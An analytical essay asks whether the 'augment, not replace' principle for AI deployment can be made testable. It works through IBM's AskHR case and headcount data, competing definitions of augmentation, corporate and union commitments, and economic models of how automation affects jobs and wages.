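# Can an "augment, not replace" principle be made operational for AI deployment?

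## The principle and the terms needed to test it

"Augment, not replace" usually means that organisations should use artificial intelligence (AI) to make people more capable in their jobs, not to do those jobs in their place. Companies that build or buy AI publish the principle as a commitment, and many unions and lawmakers ask for it. Few people object to it in that form, but it becomes hard to apply when somebody has to decide whether a particular system may go ahead.

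IBM's human resources (HR) software, AskHR, answers its employees' routine questions about pay and leave and hands the hard ones to a person. According to IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*, the software settles 94% of common questions without a human adviser and has helped to cut the HR team's operating costs by 40% in four years.

Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of HR, can make a good case that this is augmentation. HRM Asia's *IBM CHRO* reports that she told a 2025 conference she needs more entry-level HR staff than she did before AskHR. They now train to answer complex questions or talk to employees who had a bad experience with the software. But IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of several hundred HR employees. Shibu's *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* reports that IBM spent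 the savings on programmers and salespeople, so its total workforce grew. Whether this counts as replacement depends on whether we look at the HR jobs AI took over or at IBM's total workforce.

Fortune (2023) reported Krishna's plan to slow or suspend hiring for roughly 26,000 back-office roles. He thought AI and automation could replace 30% of them over five years, partly because IBM would not refill posts as people left. An employer that leaves a post empty dismisses nobody, and people will reasonably disagree about whether it has replaced anyone. Sources also differ on what the 94% figure measures. IBM applies it to common questions, HRM Asia to all employee questions, and Shibu to routine HR tasks.

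A rule built on the principle would be operational if it met three conditions:

1. Two people who apply it separately to the same proposed use reach the same verdict.
2. Somebody can detect a breach.
3. Somebody who detects a breach can act on it, for instance by stopping the system or claiming a remedy.

Legal drafters have similar requirements. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a paper on definitions in AI law, sets the standard that authorities and courts should be able to apply a definition consistently without deep technical expertise. It also repeats the scholar Schuett's observation that many definitions of AI fail because they rely on vague or colloquial words. "Augment" and "replace" are words of that kind. Applied to AskHR, the principle fails the first condition because the verdict depends on whether it protects tasks, decisions, jobs or expertise, and it doesn't specify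 which.

### Tasks, jobs and what machines do to them

A task is a unit of work that produces something of value, such as issuing a letter that confirms someone's employment. A job is a set of tasks. An HR adviser, for example, issues those letters, processes transfers and helps managers with struggling staff.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, point out that one can define a task broadly or narrowly. In the AskHR case, this choice determines whether the system counts as augmenting people or replacing them. People still answer employees' questions with a machine's help, but the machine has taken over the narrower task of telling an employee what the sickness policy is. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) argues that AI automates some tasks and collaborates with experts in others, but cannot do both at the same time in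 the same task. That may well be right once somebody has defined where each task begins and ends, but the person who does so will often be the one proposing the system.

Automation means a machine takes over a task a person used to do, as when a robot installs the electrical cabling in a new building. Augmentation means a machine makes a person more capable or productive at work they still do, as when an electrician swaps a hand tool for an electric cable stripper. Both examples come from Acemoglu and colleagues, and most people would classify them the same way.

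Beyond that, definitions of augmentation differ. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) classifies tasks by how technology is likely to affect them, using a written coding rule with four answers: substitute, augment, both or unclear. Under that rule, a technology augments a task only if it reduces the human labour on a nontrivial share of it, even where a person stays central. Convenience gains count as neither substitution nor augmentation. Two coders following this rule might agree quite often, but a union that had bargained for "augmentation" would not expect the term to mean fewer hours of work.

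*When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) instead sets six conditions for augmentation. For example, the gain must remain after counting all the time people spend checking and repairing the AI's output, and junior staff must still be able to enter the occupation and advance in it. The coding rule can label a tool "augment" today, but confirming that label under the six conditions would take much longer because some of them require repeated observation of workers.

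AI complements a kind of labour if better or cheaper AI raises demand for that labour, and substitutes for it if it lowers demand. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) illustrates both with the London taxi trade. Drivers typically spend three to four years memorising the city's streets to pass the licensing test. Digital maps substitute for that skill, and taxi drivers' wages have fallen. The same maps complement the labour of anyone who can drive but doesn't know the way.

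A tool that augments workers does not necessarily complement their labor. An electric cable stripper augments the electrician, yet Acemoglu and colleagues note that installers' wages will fall if the price of installation drops faster than output rises. A rule that allows every augmenting tool therefore cannot guarantee that workers' pay won't fall.

Expertise is know-how that a valuable task requires and that is scarce enough to command pay. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the United States the guards earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. The pay differs because almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's work in one to three days, while a controller needs years of classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. When a machine takes over part of a job, the worker loses some hours of work, and if that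 part required the scarce know-how, the worker's training also stops commanding higher pay.

### Where the idea came from

The idea predates the present AI industry, and its early authors weren't writing rules for employers. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He had a personal reason to want this, because a record he kept in 1957 of the hours he regarded as work showed that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching, calculating and plotting graphs.

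He called some large computer-centred systems of his day semi-automatic and did not count them as symbiosis. Their operators were left with the functions that engineers had found infeasible to automate, and he remarked that "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped." AskHR might be symbiotic or semi-automatic, depending on whether people get the hard questions because they are good at them or because the software can't answer them yet.

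Two further remarks in the paper make a rule harder to draft. Licklider expected the contributions of person and machine to blend so completely in many operations that analysts would struggle to separate them. He also thought the partnership would be a "fairly long interim", which might last 10 years or 500, before machines outdid the human brain at most of what it does.

The word "augment" in the principle comes from Engelbart (1962). *Augmenting Human Intellect* defines augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. Its example is an architect working at a screen, who enters surveying data, tries out a building on a steep hillside and checks whether sun glare from a window will blind drivers on the road above. A computer, which Engelbart calls the architect's "clerk", does the drawing and arithmetic. The definition covers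 only the person at the screen, not a human clerk or draughtsman who might otherwise have done that work.

A year later, Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, divided what people can do into processes that happen wholly inside the person, those that an artifact carries out alone, and composites of the two. Writing a complicated memo is composite at every step, if only because it takes pencil and paper. On this view, anyone who functions in a modern society is already heavily augmented. A rule against replacement would therefore need to compare the new division of work with the division at some earlier date.

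IBM made the idea company policy. Its *Cognitive Computing* (2017) states that the purpose of the company's AI is "to augment human intelligence". According to TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*, Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, used Licklider's word "symbiotic" to describe the relation between people and machines.

### Who would apply the rule

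The employer that deploys a system sees and controls the most. It decides which work goes to the software, whom it hires and which vacancies it fills. But it may not monitor the effects closely. Wu and colleagues observe that most organisations track AI through usage logs, spending, productivity and headcount, and a steady headcount can hide reorganised teams and shifted responsibilities.

Senior leaders and staff also disagree about what their organisations' AI is for. De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer (2026), in *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win*, surveyed 1,294 full-time desk workers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Among senior leaders, 81% thought their organisation was using AI to augment its people. Among staff with no managerial role, 53% thought so and 40% suspected the aim was automation. The survey measured beliefs about motives,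 so it doesn't show which group was right. The gap is still a reason to be wary of any rule that relies on an employer's own statement of intent.

An AI vendor can see how customers use its product but very little of what happens around it. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, classified transcripts as automation when the user handed over a whole task, and as augmentation when the user refined work with Claude or learned something. In transcripts from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, 77% showed automation and 12% augmentation. In its chat product, the split was nearly even.

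Imagine a question about a payslip in data of this sort. It would look like one employee delegating one query, with no trace of whether an HR adviser used to answer it or where that adviser is now. What the vendor does control is design, price and the terms of sale. (IBM holds both positions in the AskHR case, because it also sells Orchestrate, the product that AskHR runs on.)

Unions and governments constrain the use from outside. A union hears from its members, and a government can survey firms or demand records. In data collected by Singapore's Ministry of Manpower, 28.5% of firms reported having adopted AI, and firms reported redesigned roles (18.9%) more often than reduced headcount (6.2%). Wu and colleagues, some of whom work at the ministry, add that such statistics miss the full cost of checking and repairing AI output, and miss unofficial use altogether. Unions can strike or file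 grievances, and governments can impose fines, but both depend on others for most of the facts. The employer is best placed to detect a breach but would also be the one that committed it.

### Why want such a rule, and why doubt it

The best reason for wanting an operational principle is that AI's effects on workers depend on choices that the people harmed mostly don't make. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that how the gains are distributed depends on whether people use AI mainly to augment labour or to automate it, and he worries about a shift in economic and political power. Markets may not find a good mix on their own. Acemoglu and colleagues contend that leading firms see a higher return in automating expertise than in creating new tasks for people, and that the AI field's fixation on machines that exceed all human abilities also favours automation.

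This matters for policy only if the technology can develop in more than one direction. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, think it can, and they sketch research on systems that show their intermediate steps so that people can intervene. They also grant that automation is sometimes good and that some of its opponents act from narrow self-interest. If they are right that AI can be steered, even a rough test that told the directions apart would be worth having.

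Agrawal and colleagues doubt that any such test would identify who gains. They argue that technology that automates one worker's skills augments other workers. Digital maps took away taxi drivers' advantage, but they also let almost anyone with a car do similar work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times that number now drive for Uber alone.

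In their model, a firm needs two tasks in equal amounts, so its output is Y = min(y₁, y₂). Task 1 requires a scarce skill, while anyone can do task 2. Before AI, the firm does best by hiring only skilled workers, who do both tasks. Then a machine takes over task 1. The machine costs a share c of what it helps to produce, and splitting the tasks between machine and person wastes a share β.

A hypothetical example has three workers with two hours each, only one of them skilled, and c and β both equal to 0.4. Before the machine, the skilled worker produced one unit of output and could earn up to 1 for it, while the other two each earned 0.4 outside the trade. With the machine, all three spend their two hours on task 2, and each brings in 2(1 − β)(1 − c) = 0.72 after the machine's cost. Firms compete for workers, so each worker is paid that amount. The two unskilled workers' income nearly doubles,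 while the skilled worker's falls by more than a quarter from its earlier maximum.

If everyone in the labour market already has the skill, as Acemoglu assumed in an earlier paper, the same machine brings in nobody from outside, and adopting it lowers pay from as much as 1 to 0.72. The verdict on the machine therefore depends on how many people outside the trade could take up the remaining work, and none of them is on the payroll of the employer whose system is under review.

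## What companies commit to when they promise augmentation

Companies usually make the promise in a sentence or two on a web page about their values. Five questions help to show whether such a sentence could ever stop a system from going ahead:

1. What does it protect? Human intelligence, judgment, jobs and particular workers are different things, and a system can leave one alone while it removes another.
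2. Compared with what? "More capable" and "fewer" both need a starting point, such as last year's staffing.
3. Which act does it forbid?
4. Who decides whether a given system complies?
5. What follows a breach?

A hypothetical insurer could answer all five with this promise: "Until the end of 2028, we will not use AI to reduce the number of claims handlers below today's 400. A committee of managers and staff will settle disputes, and we will reinstate anyone who loses their job in breach of this promise." Anyone with the payroll could check whether the insurer kept its promise, though making it may be unwise because the insurer might lose half its customers in 2027.

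### IBM's principle

IBM has changed how it words the principle, and perhaps what it means the principle to protect. In its 2017 corporate responsibility report, IBM said the value of AI was its ability to augment, and not replace, "human expertise". Its Principles for Trust and Transparency state that the purpose of IBM's AI is "to augment, not replace, human intelligence". In a newer framework, IBM says it wants technology to augment "human capabilities" and drops the words "not replace".

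The 2017 wording offered workers the most, because software that lets anybody do a specialist's work arguably replaces the specialist's expertise rather than augmenting it. A promise to augment human intelligence isn't tied to any particular worker. A firm could halve its HR department and still truthfully say that AI had augmented the intelligence of the remaining staff.

IBM's *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023), a position paper from its AI Ethics Board, warns that giving AI to one worker can make a colleague's tasks obsolete. It calls this "Shift-right Intelligence-augmentation" and recommends careful planning, training and perhaps reskilling. It does not treat the colleague's loss as a breach of the augmentation principle.

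The paper supplies a baseline only for performance. It proposes indicators that compare work before and after AI is introduced, such as output, errors and the time people take to learn a new task. One of them is cost savings, including savings on labour, so a smaller wage bill would count in a system's favour. None of the indicators it describes tracks jobs, hours or unfilled posts.

The third question is the hardest to answer from IBM's text. IBM writes that AI systems should act as "support functions" and not as "completely separate, autonomous entities". That seems to limit AskHR, which settles most common questions with no human adviser. But in the same paper, IBM expects AI to carry out some operations by itself and promotes its product AI Decision Coordination, which divides decisions among AI, people and the two working together.

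A European bank shows why IBM wants that room. The bank used AI to cut the number of false fraud alerts its clerks had to review, but the clerks still felt overwhelmed and still missed a lot of fraud. IBM's tool then compared the AI models with what the clerks did. It found that in one group of alerts, clerks had almost no chance of spotting the 0.1% that mattered, so the AI should decide that whole group alone. Clerks would phone the customer about other alerts, and the likeliest frauds could go to both the clerks and a specialist team. IBM concludes that AI-only decisions may, paradoxically, augment human performance.

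This is sensible advice for a bank, but it is a very generous reading of the principle, because almost any automation frees somebody to do something else. The paper also contains a stricter test. IBM says the bank's first system did not augment human intelligence, even though it spared clerks tedious work, because they got no better at detecting fraud. By that test, AskHR augments the remaining HR advisers only if they handle hard questions better than they used to, which the 94% figure doesn't measure.

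IBM judges its own compliance through its internal Responsible Technology Board, which sets standards and oversees how the company applies its principles. In *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI*, the board adds that people must keep responsibility for decisions and that working with AI should leave them "upskilled—not deskilled". None of these texts specifies a consequence for a breach.

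IBM has made firmer commitments elsewhere. Its 1995 business-conduct policy, reproduced in IBM's *Data and Policies*, makes breaking a company guideline grounds for discipline or dismissal and has the general counsel direct periodic reviews. IBM also set a goal of investing $250 million by 2025 in apprenticeships and "new-collar" programmes, which emphasise skills over degrees, and reports that it reached $283.9 million. Outsiders can compare those two numbers, but the augmentation principle provides no comparable figures.

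### IBM's record

Krishna's forecast for back-office roles in May 2023 implied the loss of roughly 7,800 jobs over five years. IBM responded that there was "no blanket hiring 'pause' in place", according to City AM's *IBM could replace almost 8,000 jobs with AI*. The company also said it was being very selective about filling jobs that don't directly involve clients. An employer can truthfully say it has no blanket hiring pause and still eliminate jobs one after another by not refilling them when people leave.

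Two years later, when Krishna spoke about the HR staff whose work AI had taken over, he added that "our total employment has actually gone up". SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, noted that IBM did not say when the HR cuts took place. Without that date, we can't tell what starting point he was using. The year-end counts below come from IBM for 2023 onwards and from Stock Analysis' statistics page, *International Business Machines Corporation (IBM)*, for 2021 and 2022.

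| End of year | IBM employees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 282,100 | Stock Analysis |
| 2022 | 288,300 | Stock Analysis |
| 2023 | 282,200 | IBM |
| 2024 | 270,300 | IBM |
| 2025 | 264,300 | IBM |

When Krishna spoke in May 2025, IBM's latest year-end headcount was lower than any of the previous three. The only rise in the table came during 2022. He may have had a shorter period or a different measure in mind, but the year-end figures don't support the idea that the HR jobs reappeared elsewhere in a growing company. The decline continued after he spoke. Fore (2025), in *IBM's CEO admits Gen Z's hiring nightmare is real*, reported that IBM was laying off thousands of people in November 2025, days after Krishna promised to hire more graduates. By the end of that year, IBM had 24,000 fewer employees than at the end of 2022, a fall of about 8%.

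The figures don't show that AI caused the fall, since companies shrink for many reasons. IBM also bought companies in these years, including ten in 2025 according to its annual report, and these acquisitions presumably added staff. Total headcount isn't much use for checking what happened in HR either, because several hundred jobs are well under half a percent of IBM's workforce. The total could rise or fall by thousands regardless of AskHR's effect.

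IBM reports about $4.5 billion in productivity savings since the start of 2023, and it sells customers the prospect of similar savings. In *IBM CEO Krishna* (Millward, 2026), Krishna includes doing the same or more work with fewer people among the things customers need help with. IBM could fairly reply that this doesn't break its principle, which covers how it designs AI, not how many people it or its customers employ. But someone who read "augment, not replace" as a promise about jobs would have been misled.

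### Other employers, and the Raimondo initiative

Other large employers speak about AI and workers through RAISE US, a non-profit that former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched on 25 June 2026. Its main corporate partners at launch included Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Bank of America, and Fortune (2026) lists IBM among the other employers involved. By late October, RAISE US had commitments of more than $735 million towards its $1 billion goal.

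The executives' statements are warm but vague. *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026) quotes Julie Gehrki of Walmart, who expects the companies that succeed with AI to be those that "bring their people with them". Her statement is about a company's own people, which is closer to what a worker cares about than IBM's "human intelligence". But she is predicting which companies will do well, not committing Walmart to keeping anyone. John Stankey, who runs AT&T, says his company is investing in training and career pathways. That is a commitment of a kind, but his statement gives no amount or date.

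At the launch, Justin Spelhaug of Microsoft said that no single company or sector could solve the workforce's problems, and Amazon's David Zapolsky said he wanted a transition that worked "for everyone, not just a few", according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). These are reasonable things to say about a national labour market, but they would not help a manager at either company decide whether to approve a system that did a department's work.

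RAISE US focuses on what happens to workers after AI has changed or ended their jobs. Starting with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, it plans to test incentives for companies to retrain and redeploy staff, and new kinds of training and support between jobs. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), it will judge its success by whether workers "land and keep good jobs".

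That is a better measure than anything in IBM's principle, because one can check it by following a worker for two years. But it measures the programme, not the conduct of the companies that pay for it. A sponsor could automate a whole department, help everyone in it find work elsewhere, and count as a success. Many workers might accept that outcome, especially if the new job paid as well, but the sponsor would still have replaced them.

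A commentary in Fortune (2026) warns that RAISE US could give cover to companies that disrupt jobs while resisting the concrete metrics and regulation that might hold them accountable. The group addresses a small part of this concern by taking no corporate money for its policy lab, which will study AI's effects and recommend policy. It is also exploring corporate tax changes that would encourage firms to keep people working. This may test its sponsors' commitment, because IBM says in its principles that taxing automation is no effective substitute for investing in the workforce.

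### What a vendor can see

An AI vendor could in theory use its terms to forbid customers to replace workers with its product. To enforce this, it would need to know who did the work before, and usage records like Anthropic's don't contain that. A customer might also replace people slowly, by leaving vacancies unfilled, while its use of the product looked the same from month to month.

Vendors that also advise their customers see much more. At the European bank, IBM's tool recorded how long clerks spent on alerts and how much fraud they caught, and it produced rules for which decisions the clerks would no longer make. IBM also describes a project with Germany's federal employment agency, which wanted AI to route mail, extract information from documents and send automated replies. The project team worked with the agency's HR department and the affected employees, learned which new areas the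 employees wanted to move into, and helped design new posts and training for them. A vendor in that position could make redeployment a condition of the contract. This is one of the few cases where all five questions might be answered, because the parties know the staff by name before the system starts.

At the other extreme is software that customers configure themselves. On the page where IBM's board gives its best practices for augmentation, IBM also advertises its Orchestrate product as a way to "automate repetitive tasks". A customer can use Orchestrate as advertised and then dismiss the people who did those tasks.

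The US government's *AI Workforce Hub* lists 41 organisations that have pledged to share data and insights with the Department of Labor so that it can track AI's effects on the labour market. They include Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and SAP, as well as the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn. If the department can compare AI usage with vacancies and hiring, it could notice patterns that no single vendor would. But the pledge concerns the labour market as a whole, and a worker couldn't use it to show that one employer had broken its promise.

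### What the Partnership on AI asks of employers

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies and other organisations, among them IBM, asks employers for a more definite commitment. Its *AI-Implementing Companies* recommends that they commit to AI that does not lower the quality of their employees' jobs. The advice draws on journals and interviews with workers in India, sub-Saharan Africa and the United States. The workers valued some of the AI they used, but also described systems that left little room for judgment, empathy or creativity.

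It implies a usable baseline, the job as it was before the AI system was introduced. It gives workers a say in which problems AI should address and which product to buy. People who work directly with the AI should have the final judgment on decisions it supports, especially where those decisions could affect their performance reviews or lives outside work.

An employer could eliminate its worst jobs and report an improvement in job quality, because the eliminated jobs would no longer be measured. The document also says employers must not reduce employees' well-being. A dismissed worker could rely on that, but the document sets no penalty and lets the employer judge whether it has complied.

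Partnership on AI's Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity make worker voice a core principle, and its 2026 case studies look at how two companies practise it. At IBM, an HR vice president led interviews about how employees wanted AI used in their jobs. EXL, a data and AI company with more than 65,000 staff, surveyed 5,500 of them about its AI rules. According to *When Companies Listen to Employees About AI, Everyone Benefits*, IBM's employees wanted clarity, support and a chance to shape how AI entered their roles, and EXL found that clear, easily navigated rules improved compliance and innovation.

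The evidence is thin because it comes from interviews with leaders of companies that had joined a Partnership programme on this subject. The published summary doesn't mention any limit on replacement at either company. Listening to workers can also mislead. When Dakuo Wang and colleagues at IBM asked the company's data science teams about automation, people in each role thought their own work was too complex to automate but other people's was fairly easy. An employer who interviews staff one role at a time could therefore collect sincere support for automating every role.

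Listening to workers gives them influence over decisions, but not a veto. IBM's principle leaves those decisions to IBM. Some unions have negotiated clauses that go further than listening.

### How employees read their employers' intentions

Many employees have to guess what their company's AI is for. In De Neve and colleagues' survey of desk workers, only 44% said their organisation had formally announced any plans for AI. When asked about their organisation's ultimate motive, 62% chose augmentation, 34% chose automation and 4% were unsure. In retail and professional services, between 40% and 50% suspected that AI would undercut their job security.

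Respondents chose between two options. One was to augment employees by enabling "higher-value, more creative, or more effective work". The other was to automate work and reduce costs, "possibly by reducing headcount or avoiding new hiring". Neither option covers an employer that does both, as IBM did when it automated HR questions and trained its advisers for the harder ones. A respondent there has to decide which motive is the "ultimate" one, so the 62% may include many people who expect some job losses.

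The article is also inconsistent about whether leaving jobs unfilled counts as automation. Its survey question treats avoiding new hiring as a sign of automation, but the augmentation path it recommends allows "respectful right-sizing through natural attrition rather than layoffs" where necessary. IBM's 2023 plan to leave vacated posts unfilled would be automation under the question and could pass as augmentation under the advice. Company lawyers and union negotiators will do no better than these three researchers, who have thought hard about the distinction, unless their text settles what happens to vacancies.

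Suspicion seems to hurt the employer. Respondents who suspected automation were more likely to say their employer forced AI on them, and more likely to produce what De Neve and colleagues call "workslop", low-effort, low-quality AI output. Based on this and earlier research, they predict that automation will bring quick savings and then decline, as trust falls and good people leave, while augmentation will start slowly and win in the long run. The survey asked people once, in January 2026, so it can't show whether the suspicion or the bad experience came first, or that augmenting firms do better over ten years. One of the three, Kate Niederhoffer, is chief scientist at BetterUp, according to BetterUp's *The path most leaders won't take (and why it pays off)*. BetterUp sells coaching, so it stands to gain if employers invest in their staff.

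IBM's own research offers a more direct sign of trouble for its principle. In a global study, IBM (2026) found that 60% of employees worried AI was eroding their skills, and they mentioned critical thinking most often. Their worry doesn't prove that they are losing skills, but "upskilled—not deskilled" is the part of the principle that employees are best placed to judge.

### Why firms want to keep it broad

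The firms have a reasonable case, and the European bank is their strongest example. A rule that kept every task with the people already doing it would have left clerks searching through alerts with very little chance of finding the few that mattered. Customers would have lost money to fraud, and the clerks would have had more alerts to review, with no clear benefit to them.

IBM's paper adds that the right division of work changes as a person learns. A new employee may need AI as a tutor that corrects mistakes. Later the same person may want it as an adviser, then as a peer, and finally as an assistant that does the monotonous work while the person corrects its mistakes. A rule that fixed the AI's role in advance would therefore always be wrong for some workers.

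Firms can also say that they don't control the results well enough to promise them. In a 2026 business survey by S&P Global, companies adopted AI mainly to raise productivity, not to cut staff, but the share reporting job losses from AI over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. If that is right, firms could break a promise about headcount without intending to.

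But the same survey is the strongest reason to distrust a principle about companies' purposes. Every firm in it could sincerely intend to augment its people, and jobs could still fall without any firm breaching the principle. EXL's experience is also a reason to avoid vague rules, since its staff complied better and innovated more when the rules were clear. The co-chairs of IBM's board compare governance to a car's brakes, which let the driver go faster.

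A company can have good reasons to keep its general principle broad and still owe people narrower promises about particular systems. IBM already does this with apprenticeships, where it pairs the broad aim of investing in skills with a specific sum and a deadline. For AskHR, it could publish each year how many entry-level HR staff it hires and how many adviser posts it leaves empty. LaMoreaux says she needs more entry-level people than before, so IBM should be glad to publish the hiring figure.

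## Choosing what the rule protects: tasks, decisions, jobs or expertise

The hypothetical insurer that promised to keep 400 claims handlers had chosen to protect jobs. It could instead have promised that people would go on assessing the claims, that a person would approve every payout, or that the handlers' training would keep its value. Whoever drafts the rule has to choose among such promises, and each amounts to a test that somebody could apply to a proposed use of AI:

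- The task test forbids a use if a machine performs a task a person performed before.
- The decision test allows a use if a person makes, and answers for, the final decision.
- The jobs test forbids a use if it eliminates positions or paid hours.
- The expertise test forbids a use if it lowers the market value of the workers' skills.

### What speaks for each test

Most people who say "replace" probably have something like the task test in mind. An assessor can apply it before a system starts by comparing what the software will do with what staff do now, without forecasting sales or wages. Taken strictly, though, the test would forbid almost every useful tool, because even a spell-checker does some of what a proofreader used to do. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) contains a five-level scale that a drafter could use to loosen the test. At H1, an AI agent handles a task entirely on its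 own, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement. On this scale, H1 and H2 count as automation and H3 to H5 as augmentation, so a rule could forbid only H1 and H2.

Even the looser version would block changes that many workers would welcome. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, attacks the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues and lists tractors and automatic bowling pinsetters among the machines that their reasoning would make suspect. It also cites research that found low job satisfaction among cashiers, hand packers and telemarketers, and argues that machines should do more of this work so that people can move to something better.

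A rule that protects a job's existing set of tasks may also protect the wrong person. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models how employers divide tasks among jobs and finds that such a rule can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a law firm might keep its solicitors' jobs unchanged but lose the paralegals who searched the documents.

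The decision test protects the people a decision affects as well as the worker. Acemoglu and colleagues give a reason for it unrelated to jobs, which is that a machine working unsupervised has to be almost flawless, whereas a doctor can benefit from an imperfect stethoscope because the doctor still makes the diagnosis. That argument gets weaker as AI gets more reliable. The test is also easy to satisfy. If software drafts the decisions of ten clerks and one clerk approves them all, a person still formally makes each decision, but nine clerks may be out of work. The approval means even less when an AI agent has taken dozens of steps before anyone reviews them.

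The jobs test protects what many people are most afraid of losing, and an assessor can get most of the necessary evidence from payroll records. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research linking job loss, especially when it hits a whole community, to premature deaths, family break-up and substance abuse. ITIF replies that displacement is mostly temporary. In the latest US government survey it cites, about 66% of workers who had lost a job held for at least three years were working again, and most of those who found full-time work earned at least as much as before. These figures suggest that losing a job usually doesn't end a working life, but about a third of these workers were still not employed, and some of the rest had taken a pay cut.

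The expertise test protects pay, which the other three tests don't cover. Hollywood screenwriters, for example, welcomed word processors but resisted AI, including in a long strike in 2023. Both technologies take over part of a writer's work, so a strict task test would not distinguish between them. But studios pay screenwriters for crafting stories, not for typing. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that word processors only save writers time, while AI threatens to turn their storytelling into a cheap commodity.

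### Why only one type of technology is clearly good for workers

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They divide technologies into five types, only one of which always meets that definition.

Labour-augmenting technology, such as an electrician's cable stripper, makes workers better at tasks they already do. Capital-augmenting technology improves the machine, for instance by making the stripper lighter and faster. In both cases the division of tasks between people and machines hardly changes, and pay could rise or fall, depending on how far prices fall.

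Automating technology, such as the cable-installing robot, makes the electrician's cabling skill worth little in any later job, however much cabling customers order. Acemoglu and colleagues classify this type of technology as not pro-worker, though they add that the robot would make very little expertise obsolete if anyone could learn to install cable in a few hours.

Expertise-levelling technology lets people do work that once required more expertise. Measuring a patient's blood oxygen used to take a phlebotomist to draw the blood, a lab technician to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can do it alone. The medical technician becomes more useful, but the people who used to do the work lose some of their scarcity value unless they can spend the freed time on harder cases.

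New task-creating technology produces work that nobody did before. Ethernet networks, fibre optics and lighting that responds to whether a room is occupied have made the cabling in buildings much more complicated, and electricians need new know-how to plan and maintain it. Because the work is new, nobody's skill loses value and people end up doing a larger share of all tasks, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues call this type alone "unambiguously pro-worker". It has also been very important historically, as more than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

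"Unambiguously" is still a bit too strong, because new tasks can be poorly paid. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and warehouse picking was arguably a new occupation. But almost anyone could learn it, so the pay was low. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call it closer to "more work" than to "new work", so a new task counts only if it needs scarce know-how. The new tasks may also go to different people from those who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation in the United States mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work appeared in professional, technical and managerial occupations.

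Their main example is three imaginary AI tools for aircraft maintenance. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and they must pass federal exams to be certified.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a worker's hard hat to monitor the work and give instructions, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain a plane. Airlines would no longer need to pay for technicians' skills, so Acemoglu and colleagues expect technicians' pay to fall even if airlines hire more of them.

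The AMT Assistant, named for the technicians' job title, also advises a person working on a plane, but one who needs training and experience. It recommends tests and repairs, completes the paperwork and creates practice cases that help technicians learn faster. Experienced technicians may have some reservations about it, since novices could now do some of the sophisticated work that used to be theirs.

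AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft. Few people do that work yet and demand for it is growing fast, so the newcomers don't take work from existing workers. That will last until the newcomers are established and a later version of the tool trains people to compete with them. Acemoglu and colleagues say they are less worried about this.

An inspector who looked only at the software might struggle to tell the Automator from the Assistant, because both examine the aircraft and suggest what to do next. They differ in whether the airline still needs a trained person, which would show up in its hiring requirements.

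Another pair of tools lacks even that clue. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, prompts them through their tasks, checks by camera whether they have met the contract's specifications and sends them back if they haven't. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only the first potentially pro-worker and attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology". They say they don't know whether employers will end up using the first tool like the second. A rule can't do much about an intention that may change after the purchase, but it could forbid particular uses, such as dismissing a cleaner based on the camera's findings.

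### What a productivity gain does to the number of jobs

The jobs test looks the easiest to apply because employers already count their staff, but those counts depend heavily on customer demand. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) sets out a simple model of why the same kind of technology can add jobs in one industry and remove them in another.

Let Q be an industry's output, L the number of workers and A the output per worker, so that Q = A × L. In a competitive market, the price falls to the labour cost of one unit, w/A, where w is the wage. If demand has a constant price elasticity e, the quantity that customers buy varies as the price to the power of −e. With the wage fixed, this quantity varies as A to the power of e. Since L = Q/A, employment varies as A to the power of (e − 1). A productivity gain therefore adds jobs if e is above 1 and removes them if e is below 1.

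Suppose an industry has 100 workers and AI makes each of them 25% more productive. This is realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gains from AI at 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. The price falls by 20%. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5, customers buy about 12% more and the industry needs about 89 workers. If e is 1.5, customers buy about 40% more and the industry needs about 112 workers.

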